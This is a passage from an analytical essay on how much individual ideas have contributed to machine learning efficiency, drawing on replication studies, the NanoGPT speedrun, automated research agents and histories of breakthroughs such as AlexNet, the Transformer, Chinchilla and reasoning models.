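Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft appeared to use computation about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within a major developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

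Differences in training data probably explain some of the 41x spread, so it is weaker evidence of powerful secret ideas than it may look. Millidge uses Microsoft's small Phi models as an example of carefully targeted training data. Developers can also train a small model on text written by a large one, and estimates of the small model's computation usually leave out the computation used to train the large one. Some of the spread could also come from developers specialising their models for different tasks, or from errors in the data used to estimate it. Mertens and colleagues' method can't show whether a developer's advantage comes from one idea or many.

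Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to computation. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, training computation rose almost 5,000-fold, which alone could account for the entire improvement in score. The researchers used rough outside estimates for some secret models, but leaving those models out didn't change the overall pattern. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because the developers chose how much computation to use knowing how good their methods were.

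### Amodei's multipliers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, can see ideas that outsiders can't. In a 2025 essay quoted by Byrnes, he says that every leading company regularly finds improvements he calls "compute multipliers". Small ones of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x appear "every once in a while". His team published an estimate of 1.68x a year in 2020, and he guesses that progress is now about 4x a year.

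Amodei doesn't say how many of each kind there are, but a plausible mixture over five years would be one 10x idea, four 2x ideas and ten 1.2x ideas. Together these would improve efficiency about a thousandfold, which is equivalent to 4x a year.

| Invented mixture over five years | Combined gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| One idea worth 10x | 10x | 33% |
| Four ideas worth 2x | 16x | 40% |
| Ten ideas worth 1.2x | 6.2x | 26% |

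The largest of the fifteen ideas contributes a third of the 991x total, which is a large share but much less than the Transformer's 72%. If Amodei's account is right, progress inside the leading companies is faster and less concentrated than Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests.

Byrnes doesn't think the total can be that large. At 4x a year, seven years of work on Transformers would have improved efficiency about 16,000-fold. Some commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average over seven years. Byrnes accepts that progress may have been somewhat slower earlier, but still reads the essay as implying at least 3,000x. Three of the 10x ideas alone would give 1,000x.

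He can find less than a 10x efficiency gain from improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Other work made it practical for models to handle much longer passages of text, but he isn't sure how to measure that gain. Engineers also made programs run faster on particular chips, but this gain is limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

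He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It then buys many more chips, which are harder to coordinate, so the figure falls to 40%. When its engineers get the figure back to 60%, this looks like a 1.5x efficiency improvement inside the company. But an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% shouldn't multiply by 1.5 again. Published figures are consistent with this explanation. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025, and the share of capacity they used had changed by less than a factor of two.

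The same commenter thought Byrnes had underestimated the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, while the published descriptions of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 include many others. The commenter estimated that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, is worth about 2x by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5x to 10x after such comments. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that these innovations were important, but came after the period they had studied.

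Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and feels strange correcting someone as knowledgeable about it as Amodei. His argument is stronger for published methods than for what companies keep secret. Amodei may also be including gains from better data, although Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording suggests that.

### Checking the total against nanochat

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to Karpathy, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat takes three hours on eight chips and costs about $73. That is a nearly 600-fold drop in cost over seven years.

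Byrnes suggests how the 600x might break down.

| Source | Multiplier | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8x | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5x | 14% |

Excluding hardware improvements, the gain is 100x, or a little under 2x a year, which is much slower than 4x a year. If the breakdown is right, no single source dominates.

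But only the 600x was measured. Byrnes took the hardware figure from a general trend and chose the others to be consistent with his account, so the breakdown shows that his account is possible but doesn't really test it. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, so if companies have found methods that help mainly in very large training runs, nanochat wouldn't benefit from them. And since both models are Transformers, the comparison leaves out the change from LSTMs, as the data experiment does.

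### Counting scale and data as well

The Transformer's 72% is a share of the efficiency gain only. Over about the same period, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the computation used for training grew by a factor of around ten million. If we combine this growth with the 3,360x efficiency gain, the Transformer's share of the total falls to about 24%, and two-thirds comes from using more computation.

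Even the 352x gain required large budgets. At the smallest scale in the experiments, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer improved efficiency only about 6x. That is 30% of the later gain on a log scale, and the other 70% appeared as developers trained larger models. We could credit that 70% to the idea, because spending the same money on LSTMs would have achieved much less, or to the money, because the idea alone gave only 6x. A small team that found another idea like the Transformer might get a useful improvement on its own computers, but most of the benefit would go to whoever could afford to use it at scale.

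Data is harder to include in the same calculation because the experiments on data used test scores, while the reconstruction used loss. But if better data did produce two-thirds of the gain on tests after 2019, all the ideas about model design together would explain only the remaining third.

How often a forecaster should expect a very large idea also depends on the period. Between 2012 and 2023, one idea improved efficiency by a factor of hundreds at the largest budgets, but none of the public changes after 2019 that these studies tested comes close. The best candidate since then is probably training models to reason at length before they answer, which Epoch AI's review puts at roughly 10x on some tests of science and mathematics. That figure leaves out the much greater computation a model needs to reason for longer each time someone uses it.

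## How much does a typical new machine learning idea improve on the last method?

Nearly the whole field adopted the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, but a base rate also has to account for the far larger number of proposals that most people ignored. Papers that introduce new methods nearly always report a gain, so better evidence comes from researchers who test other people's ideas side by side.

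### Early replications

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer, using the same code and training recipe for each. Most gave no improvement. This may explain why people were still using something close to the original design despite years of proposed improvements.

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) compared optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the study found that the best optimiser depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could explain most of the speed-ups claimed for new ones.

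### Nineteen newer changes to the Transformer

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the first exercise with more recent ideas and larger models. They trained a baseline model of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 altered versions on the same text, then scored each on twelve sets of questions. (The paper counts 20 modifications, including the baseline.) Six of the altered versions seemed better than the baseline, six seemed worse, and seven showed no clear difference.

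If none of the 19 changes had any effect, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance test by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant. One, Softpick, lets a model ignore unhelpful words completely and raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. Training with the other, HybridNorm, became unstable at 3 billion parameters and could not be finished.

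Even two may be too many, because the researchers estimated the random variation between training runs from only three runs of the baseline. They also ran Softpick three times, and a test that accounts for so few runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is above the corrected significance threshold of about 0.0026.

However, the researchers kept the learning rate and most other settings the same for every version. Some of the methods that failed may only have needed different settings, so the true number of useful ideas could be higher than two.

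The choice of measure mattered too. Replacing part of the Transformer's attention mechanism with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points. That version would have ranked close to the baseline if researchers replicating the work had measured only loss.

### Claimed and measured speed-ups for optimisers

Most developers train language models with an optimiser called AdamW. Wen and colleagues list ten newer optimisers and the speed-ups over AdamW that their inventors claimed. The claimed speed-up was 2x for eight of them, 1.4x for one and 3x for another.

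They then tested ten alternatives to AdamW, including five from that list, on models with between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimiser by changing one setting at a time until no single change helped. For the largest model, they extrapolated the best settings from those of the smaller models.

| Optimiser | Speed-up over AdamW |
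|---|---|
| Most common claim for a new optimiser | 2x |
| Largest measured speed-up | 1.4x |
| Those that adjust each parameter separately | Under 1.2x on average |
| Those that adjust whole blocks of parameters together, in models under 0.52 billion parameters | About 1.3x |
| The same kind, at 1.2 billion parameters | About 1.1x |

On a log scale, a 1.1x gain is only about a seventh of the 2x that inventors usually claim. The real saving could be even smaller, because Wen and colleagues mainly compared how much text each optimiser needed. Optimisers that adjust whole blocks of weights also take up to 10% longer per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1x gain.

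These gains shrink as models get larger, whereas the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. If the trend continued, the best new optimisers would barely help in the largest models. But the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a version of Muon, one of the optimisers in the test, so they presumably found that it still helped at that scale.

### How a gain disappears

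Much of the difference between the claims and the measurements comes from weak baselines. Someone who invents an optimiser will usually try many settings until it works well, but may take the settings for AdamW from an older paper. The reported improvement then includes the benefit of tuning as well as the benefit of the new idea.

Several papers on new optimisers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues used that recipe to train a model with 100 million parameters and found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. This gain is as large as the speed-up claimed for most of the new optimisers.

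Suppose AdamW needs 100 hours with the copied learning rate and 50 hours with a good one, while a carefully tuned new optimiser needs 45. The inventor would report a speed-up of 2.2x. Only 1.1x would come from the new optimiser, and the rest would come from tuning the learning rate, which anyone using AdamW could do with a few extra training runs.

Using identical settings for both methods is also unfair, because even similar optimisers can need very different settings. The best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping the comparison early can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimisers can reverse near the end of training as the learning rate falls.

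Careful tests can still give conflicting results. Another benchmark from 2025 ranked two other optimisers above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above both. They think the results differ mostly because the other researchers had the model process much less text before each adjustment.

The AlgoPerf competition's rules are meant to prevent weak baselines. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl et al., 2023) argues that progress on training methods had stalled because nobody had a convincing way to compare them. AlgoPerf measures how long each entry takes to reach a set target on several tasks, using the same hardware. The organisers also drew variants of the tasks at random, which makes it harder to tune an entry for one test, as *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg et al., 2025) describes. According to Wen and colleagues, the competition confirmed that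 adjusting whole blocks of parameters together beats AdamW, and that an older technique called Nesterov momentum does too. So some of the claimed gains are real, even if the original papers exaggerated them.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every new idea has to beat the current best method, so the baseline keeps getting stronger. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records. The first, based on Karpathy's copy of GPT-2, took 45 minutes, and the 41st, in October 2025, took 2.345 minutes.

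Dividing each record time by the next gives 40 improvement factors, which multiply to 19.7x. The median factor is 1.034x. On a log scale, the largest factor, 1.47x, accounts for 13% of the total gain, and the four largest together account for 46%. Progress was therefore fairly concentrated, but every step's share was far below the Transformer's 72%.

Even the largest steps weren't all single new ideas. The largest, at 1.47x, combined four changes. The second largest, at 1.43x, came partly from tuning the learning rate, so the contest began with a weak baseline. The third largest, also 1.43x, came mainly from switching to a newly released software tool.

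Muon was probably the most important new idea in the contest. The record that introduced it was a 1.26x improvement, with a log share of 8%. Two later records improved Muon and divided its work between the chips. If those records count as part of the same idea, its gain rises to 1.63x and its log share to 16%, more than that of any single record.

The gains became much smaller over time. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports the time for the 77th record, which allows a rough comparison with later steps.

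| Records | Period | Combined gain | Average gain per record | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–21 | June 2024 to January 2025 | 15.3x | 15% | 47% |
| 22–41 | May to October 2025 | 1.29x | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 42–77 | Up to March 2026 | About 1.6x | About 1.4% | Not calculated |

The median gain fell from about 9% in the first group to 1% in the second. If we model research as random draws, a distribution with a Pareto tail would have kept these percentages the same, so the fall looks more like a search approaching a limit. But the average gain then stopped shrinking, and records came more often.

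A simpler explanation is that early contestants were catching up with already published methods. METR estimates that ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, compared with 3.0 times for adapted ideas and 1.6 times for ideas invented for the contest. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, while a third of later records did. Most of the research effort behind the 15.3x gain therefore took place before the contest and outside it.

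In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach treats the speedrun as a condensed version of the seven years of progress since GPT-2. Spread over that period, the gain is about 1.6x a year. Nearly all of it came from doing less computation, and very little from using the chips more efficiently.

A record can include several changes, so the factors above may overstate what a typical idea contributes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 separate changes during 2025. The savings ranged from half a second to 4 seconds, with a median of 1.5 seconds, or about 1% of the training time.

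Larger improvements still happen occasionally. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, reports saving 5.6 seconds in January 2026, mostly by giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring words. Judging by the records before and after it, this was a 4% to 7% improvement.

### Changes in rules and hardware

After the 21st record, the organisers began timing ten previously untimed training steps and banned a software setting that saved about 3 seconds. These changes and a newer version of PyTorch raised the same entry's time from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. The factors above use the longer time as the starting point for the 22nd record, because the next three records would all appear slower than the 21st if compared with its original time.

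The next four records also probably missed the target loss, by only about 0.001. The organisers kept them because one of the organisers' own changes probably caused the miss.

The rules fix the type of chip, but times still vary between machines with the same chips. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one record by a group of students at Yale, reports that a rented machine with eight H100s took 85.9 seconds to run code with an official time of around 81.8 seconds. That 5% difference is larger than any of the improvements in the second group of records, so a late record is weak evidence of an improvement unless the old and new code run on the same machine. Software updates from outside the contest also lower times. One record came entirely from installing a new version of PyTorch, which made training 9% faster.

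It isn't clear how much of the speedrun's progress would help with large models. Jordan and colleagues scaled up a version from October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2's score on one test for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold reduction in cost. At that point the small model was training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the first record. Most of the gain seems to have carried over to a model about twelve times the size, although the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the large model was measured by a test score and the small one by a target loss.

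### Failed attempts at a record

The record list leaves out failed attempts, but the Yale students describe theirs. They tried about two dozen changes, including several recently published optimisers. They dropped about a third after a single training run, and most of the others also made things worse. The one that worked removed redundant information from part of the model and cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, or 0.7%.

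They suggest that additions could improve results more easily than replacements could. Other contestants had spent months tuning every existing part, so an untuned replacement started at a disadvantage, while an addition only had to be better than nothing. This is the reverse of weak-baseline bias, because an idea can fail against a highly tuned system even if it would have worked equally well or better with as much tuning.

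Some ideas were also unsuited to such short training runs. Several of the optimisers rely on averages that build up over many steps, and a run lasts only about 1,500 steps, so those optimisers might do better in a longer run.

### What automated search finds

AI agents can now try hundreds of small changes without a person running each experiment, and their logs make failures unusually easy to count. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent repeatedly changes a model's training code, runs it and keeps the changes that help. Fortune (2026) reports that in one test the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), applying these improvements to a larger version of nanochat reduced the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

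That is a total gain of 1.12x, from about 3% of the experiments. If the gains multiply, the average successful change made training 0.6% faster. Karpathy had already tuned the model by hand, so the baseline was fairly strong. Some of the 20 changes could still be flukes, since the agent chose the best results from hundreds of noisy runs, but the larger model also improved, which suggests that at least some were real.

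The success rate can vary a lot between searches. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes another run that kept 29 changes out of 276, or about 11%. The rate depends partly on how much room for improvement is left and how small a gain the agent will accept.

A larger search produced a smaller gain over the best human result. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving two agents a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimiser and a few related settings. They had to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Over two weeks, the agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 in the best human entry.

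The agents started well behind that human entry and caught up partly by copying it, so the 2% understates how much they improved on their own starting point. But they relied heavily on ideas that people were publishing during the contest. When Prime Intellect required them to propose new ideas, none improved on the baseline. They also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. In the most thorough clean-up, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record.

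Prime Intellect calls its results a lower bound on what such agents can do. Wang (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Recursive later did somewhat better, cutting the main contest's record in June from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or about 3%. That is more than twice the average gain from the later records, but we can't compare how productive the searches were without a count of the failed attempts.

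AI agents had already shared credit with people for four of the 77 records that METR studied. METR judged the changes behind those four records to be fairly shallow, but similar to other recent changes by people. In one case, an agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting, a problem the human contestants had missed for months.

### A rough spread of sizes

These sources measure different things, so combining them requires some guesswork. The table estimates how 1,000 small changes would perform if tested on an already well-tuned system.

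| Result | Changes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No detectable gain, or worse performance | 890–970 |
| Gain below 3% | 25–100 |
| Gain between 3% and 2x | 2–20 |
| Gain of 2x or more | 0–4 |

The first row comes from the success rates of 3% and 11% in Karpathy's two searches. The next two rows assume that about 5% to 20% of successful changes are worth more than 3%. Only one of the 20 records from May to October 2025 was worth that much. None of the 700 changes in Karpathy's first search can have doubled efficiency, since the total gain was 1.12x. But if 4 in every 1,000 such changes doubled efficiency, a search of 700 would still have about a 6% chance of finding none.

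Published methods should do better than this, because their inventors have already discarded many failures. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes, and two passed their strictest significance test. Wen and colleagues measured gains of 1.1x to 1.4x from the best optimisers. Gains can also be larger when the baseline is weak, as in the early speedrun records.

The table is a poor guide to entirely new designs. The tests mostly changed one part of a Transformer at a time, and a search like that would never have turned an LSTM into a Transformer. All the models were also small, so the tests could have missed ideas that help mainly at large scale.

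The leading AI companies have much better data on how much new ideas help. Amodei says the companies "sometimes" find improvements of about 2x, which is larger than the gain from any single change in the well-tuned public tests. Their ideas may be better, or may work better in large models, but some of the gains could also come from comparisons with weak baselines. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the companies don't publish full records of what they tried, what failed and how much computation they used.

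## Were machine learning's largest breakthroughs cheap and overlooked?

A typical successful change to a well-tuned Transformer gains about a percent. If overlooked ideas that took little effort sometimes produce enormous gains, the evidence should be in the histories of the few ideas that changed how the whole field works. The six mentioned most often are AlexNet (2012), residual connections (2015), attention and the Transformer (2014–2017), the Chinchilla correction (2022), chain-of-thought prompting (2022) and reasoning models (2024–2025).

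For each case, we ask how long the main idea had been available, how many people and how much computation the decisive work took, how large the first measured gain was, and how much later work added. Several of these ideas were decades old but useless until someone had enough data or fast enough chips, so the time between when an idea became usable and when someone used it is more informative than its age.

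### Old ideas that had to wait

AlexNet was the image recognition program that led most researchers in the field to use neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which a program labels photographs and gets five guesses at each. It failed on 15.3% of them, and the next best entry failed on 26.2%. The winning error rates in the two previous years were 28.2% and 25.8%. At that pace, reaching 15.3% would have taken a little over four years instead of one, so AlexNet was roughly three years ahead of the trend, though that trend is based on only two years of results.

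Training AlexNet took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Yann LeCun had trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, and Karpathy writes in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that AlexNet's design and training method are very similar to LeCun's. But AlexNet's creators had 1.2 million photographs to train on, compared with LeCun's 7,291 tiny images. Karpathy sees no single eureka moment, and gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who improved chips, hard drives and software, and to the online services that helped ImageNet's creators collect and label the photographs.

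The opportunity that led to AlexNet had existed for about three years, not 23. It depended on Nvidia's tools for general-purpose programming of graphics chips, released in 2007, and on ImageNet, which appeared in 2009. At least two groups were pursuing it, although most computer vision researchers were not. By 2011 a group in Switzerland was already winning smaller image contests with convolutional networks on graphics chips.

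By the end of 2015 the best error rate had fallen from 25.8% to 3.57%. On a log scale, AlexNet accounts for about a quarter of that fall, and later work accounts for the rest.

Four researchers at Microsoft achieved that 3.57% with residual connections. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that developers had been adding more layers to their networks, but beyond a certain depth the extra layers increased the error even on the training images. This was strange, because an extra layer could copy its input without increasing the error. The researchers added shortcuts that carry the input x around a few layers and add it to their output. If the ideal result is H(x), the layers need to learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, so when copying is best, they only have to learn to output zero.

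The shortcuts added no parameters and almost no computation. They cut the error on a single guess from 28.5% to 25.0% in a network with 34 layers, but only from 27.94% to 27.88% in one with 18 layers. Anyone who had tried the idea only on a shallower network would probably have dropped it.

Textbooks from the mid-1990s describe some kinds of shortcut. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) published a more similar design in *Highway Networks*, seven months before the Microsoft paper. Their shortcuts had adjustable gates, an idea borrowed from the LSTM, so the network could learn how much of the input to pass along unchanged. The group trained networks of up to 100 layers, but only on small images. The Microsoft team removed the gates and showed a gain on ImageNet. The problem that shortcuts addressed was recent, because researchers had only just developed the techniques that let such deep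 networks start learning at all. The old idea had probably been useful for no more than a year or two when two groups arrived at versions of it in the same year.

Judging by the training settings, the largest network took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, some twenty times as much as AlexNet. The gain over the best existing designs was also smaller than the comparison with plain 34-layer networks suggests. Given five guesses per photograph, the best earlier single networks misclassified about 5.7% of photographs and the 152-layer residual network 4.5%, a fifth fewer. Most of the later value came from using its shortcuts in other designs, including the Transformer.

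### Attention and the Transformer

Attention began as a fix for translation programs. In these programs, one network read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another wrote the translation from that list. This worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the second network use every word of the original instead. For each word it writes, the second network calculates a weight for each original word and takes a weighted average, so the most relevant words count most.

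Three people did this work, and each model trained for about five days. Attention raised the English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. An older kind of translation system still scored higher, at 33.3. The idea can't have been overlooked for long, since neural translation of this kind was only about a year old.

Less than three years later, eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the word-by-word network and kept the attention. They named the result the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The field was crowded, and several people were close to the same design. The paper cites three recent designs that also cut down on word-by-word processing, including one from Facebook that had appeared only a month earlier. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed the Transformer,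 had also co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network to compare sentences.

The size of the Transformer's first measured gain depends on the comparison. For English to German, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of training. The best earlier single model had scored 26.0 with six times as much computation, and the best combination of several models had scored 26.4 with 23 times as much. For English to French, the smaller Transformer scored below every earlier neural model compared. The larger one beat them all, using about a fifth as much computation as the best single model among them. In a separate translation program, *Marian* (2018), a Transformer scored 1.2 BLEU higher than a deep recurrent model on a different set of sentences. The improvement was useful, but nobody could have predicted from it that Transformers would take over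 the field.

All the training reported in *Attention Is All You Need* ran on one machine with eight chips, for 12 hours for the smaller model and three and a half days for the larger. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the published experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A single H100 chip, running at 40% of its capacity, could do that in a little over a day. The estimate excludes any experiments that went unreported, and *Attention Is All You Need* credits one author with testing "countless model variants". It also excludes the earlier work that the design combined, such as attention and residual connections.

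Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of *Highway Networks*, traces the idea to a network he designed in 1991. If he is right, the breakthrough came 26 years after the idea, but the computers of 1991 were much too slow to show its value. Most of the gain came after the breakthrough, as developers trained larger models.

### Cheap to state, costly to verify?

The Chinchilla rule is simple: as the budget grows, the amount of training text should grow at the same rate as the size of the network. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had published a rule that favoured larger networks. Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in March 2022, after training more than 400 models. Between those dates, developers spent large sums on networks that were too big for their training text, including one from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters.

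Barnett estimates that testing the correction took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as testing the Transformer. That estimate apparently leaves out the final demonstration, in which DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text), while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla's training run alone needed about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

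Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60% for Gopher. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their smaller runs allows a rough conversion into computation:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. If DeepMind had kept enlarging Gopher by the Kaplan rule, it would have needed about eight times the computation to reach 1.94. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues used gives a gain closer to 15x at this budget, so whether Chinchilla's gain exceeds 10x depends on the calculation.

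Finding the mistake may not have required much money, though. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both rules using models with fewer than a billion parameters. They traced the difference between the rules to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted the computation in a network's last layer, and to training settings that didn't suit models of every size. A university group could probably have done the same work in 2020.

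A small group also could not have shown that the new rule held for a model as large as Gopher, and it would have had little practical reason to look for the rule, because the old and new rules perform about equally well on small compute budgets. The groups that could benefit from the correction were the ones that could afford to test it, and they still took two years to find it. Chinchilla is therefore good evidence that a well-funded and crowded field can overlook a large gain, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have achieved that gain.

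### The cheapest large gain

Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training. In a January 2022 paper, Jason Wei and eight colleagues at Google gave language models eight worked examples that showed the reasoning as well as the answer, and the models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on a set of school maths problems.

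On that test, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9% with worked reasoning, well above the 17.9% that the 540-billion-parameter version scored without it. The smaller model had used about an eighth of the training computation, so the gain from worked reasoning was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 8x, and probably much more. But the smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse with worked reasoning than without it. On problems that take only one step, the method helped little at any model size.

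In 2020, some hobbyists noticed that GPT-3 did arithmetic better when they made it work in steps. By late 2021, researchers at Google were training models to write out intermediate steps. The opportunity was therefore open for at most about twenty months, and probably less, because the version of GPT-3 that did well in the 2022 experiments came later and had extra training. Anyone could pay to use that version, and running the whole maths test on it would have cost around $100 at the time.

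Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a cheap and overlooked breakthrough. But it depended on models that only a few companies could afford to train, and those companies benefited as soon as they read the paper. Within two months, another team at Google raised PaLM's score to 74% by generating many solutions and taking the most common answer.

The next step was to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason well. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and adjusts itself towards whatever earned a reward. The general method is decades old, and researchers were training language models on their own successful reasoning by March 2022. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a paper by about 200 authors describing its method. Reinforcement learning raised the score of an early version of R1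 on a difficult school maths contest from 15.6% to 71%.

DeepSeek later reported that R1's additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, so the additional training took about 5% as many. Once the method was public, a student at Berkeley reproduced part of the effect on a number puzzle for less than $30. He used an open model with 3 billion parameters, and a version with half a billion didn't learn to reason. The open model had come out in the same month as o1, so a small team might not have had a suitable model much earlier.

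Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate the value of this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve to the test scores of ordinary GPT models with different training budgets, and used it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The gain was about 9x on a set of difficult science questions. Their central estimate is around 10x, but individual results range from 1x to 100x.

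Ho and Berg based this estimate on a curve fitted to few models, and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also couldn't fully separate the effect of better training from that of using more computation when the model is run. For Anthropic's Claude models, they attribute the gain about equally to the two, and extended reasoning produced 10 to 20 times as much text. If the split is even on a log scale, the training alone gives only about 3x. The gains were concentrated in subjects such as maths, and about a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

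Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer on these tests. This is compatible with the Transformer's gain of several hundred times in 2023, because that figure is for predicting ordinary text and comes from extrapolating to much larger budgets. At the scale of its first experiments, the Transformer's gain was also about 10x.

### The six cases compared

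The table lists attention and the Transformer separately. "Time available" is a rough judgement of how long people had the data, chips and models needed to make the idea work before it succeeded.

| Idea | Time available | People and computation | First measured gain | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | About 3 years | 3 authors; 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up | Three-quarters of the fall in error by 2015 |
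| Residual connections | 1–2 years | 4 authors; about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the largest network | Error cut from 28.5% to 25.0% with 34 layers | Most of the value, through other designs |
| Attention | Under 1 year | 3 authors; about 5 days per model | BLEU raised from 17.8 to 26.8 | Became the basis of the Transformer |
| Transformer | Under 3 years | 8 authors; 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 6x over the best single model in German | Grew to hundreds of times at 2023 budgets |
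| Chinchilla | About 2 years | 22 authors; about 7 × 10²³ FLOP | About 8x, or 15x by another formula | Grows with the budget |
| Chain of thought | Under 20 months | 9 authors; no training | Over 8x on school maths | Better sampling, then reasoning models |
| Reasoning models | Up to 2.5 years | About 200 authors for R1; 147,000 chip-hours plus the base model | About 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x | Still under way |

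None of these ideas went unused for more than about three years after it became usable. By comparison, the activated sludge process seems to have been usable for about thirty years before anyone used it. AlexNet and residual connections were mostly held up by a lack of hardware, data or a way to train deeper networks. Reasoning models probably needed base models that found the right answer often enough to learn from it. Chinchilla and chain of thought were the two most clearly overlooked ideas, and both were useful only with very large models.

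However, the table can include only ideas that somebody has found. If a low-effort idea has been available since 2012 and nobody has noticed it, it has already waited longer than any idea in the table. The short waits are therefore weaker evidence against overlooked ideas than they seem. The number of authors is also a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out failed searches and how long each author worked.

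### Could a small group have paid for the experiments?

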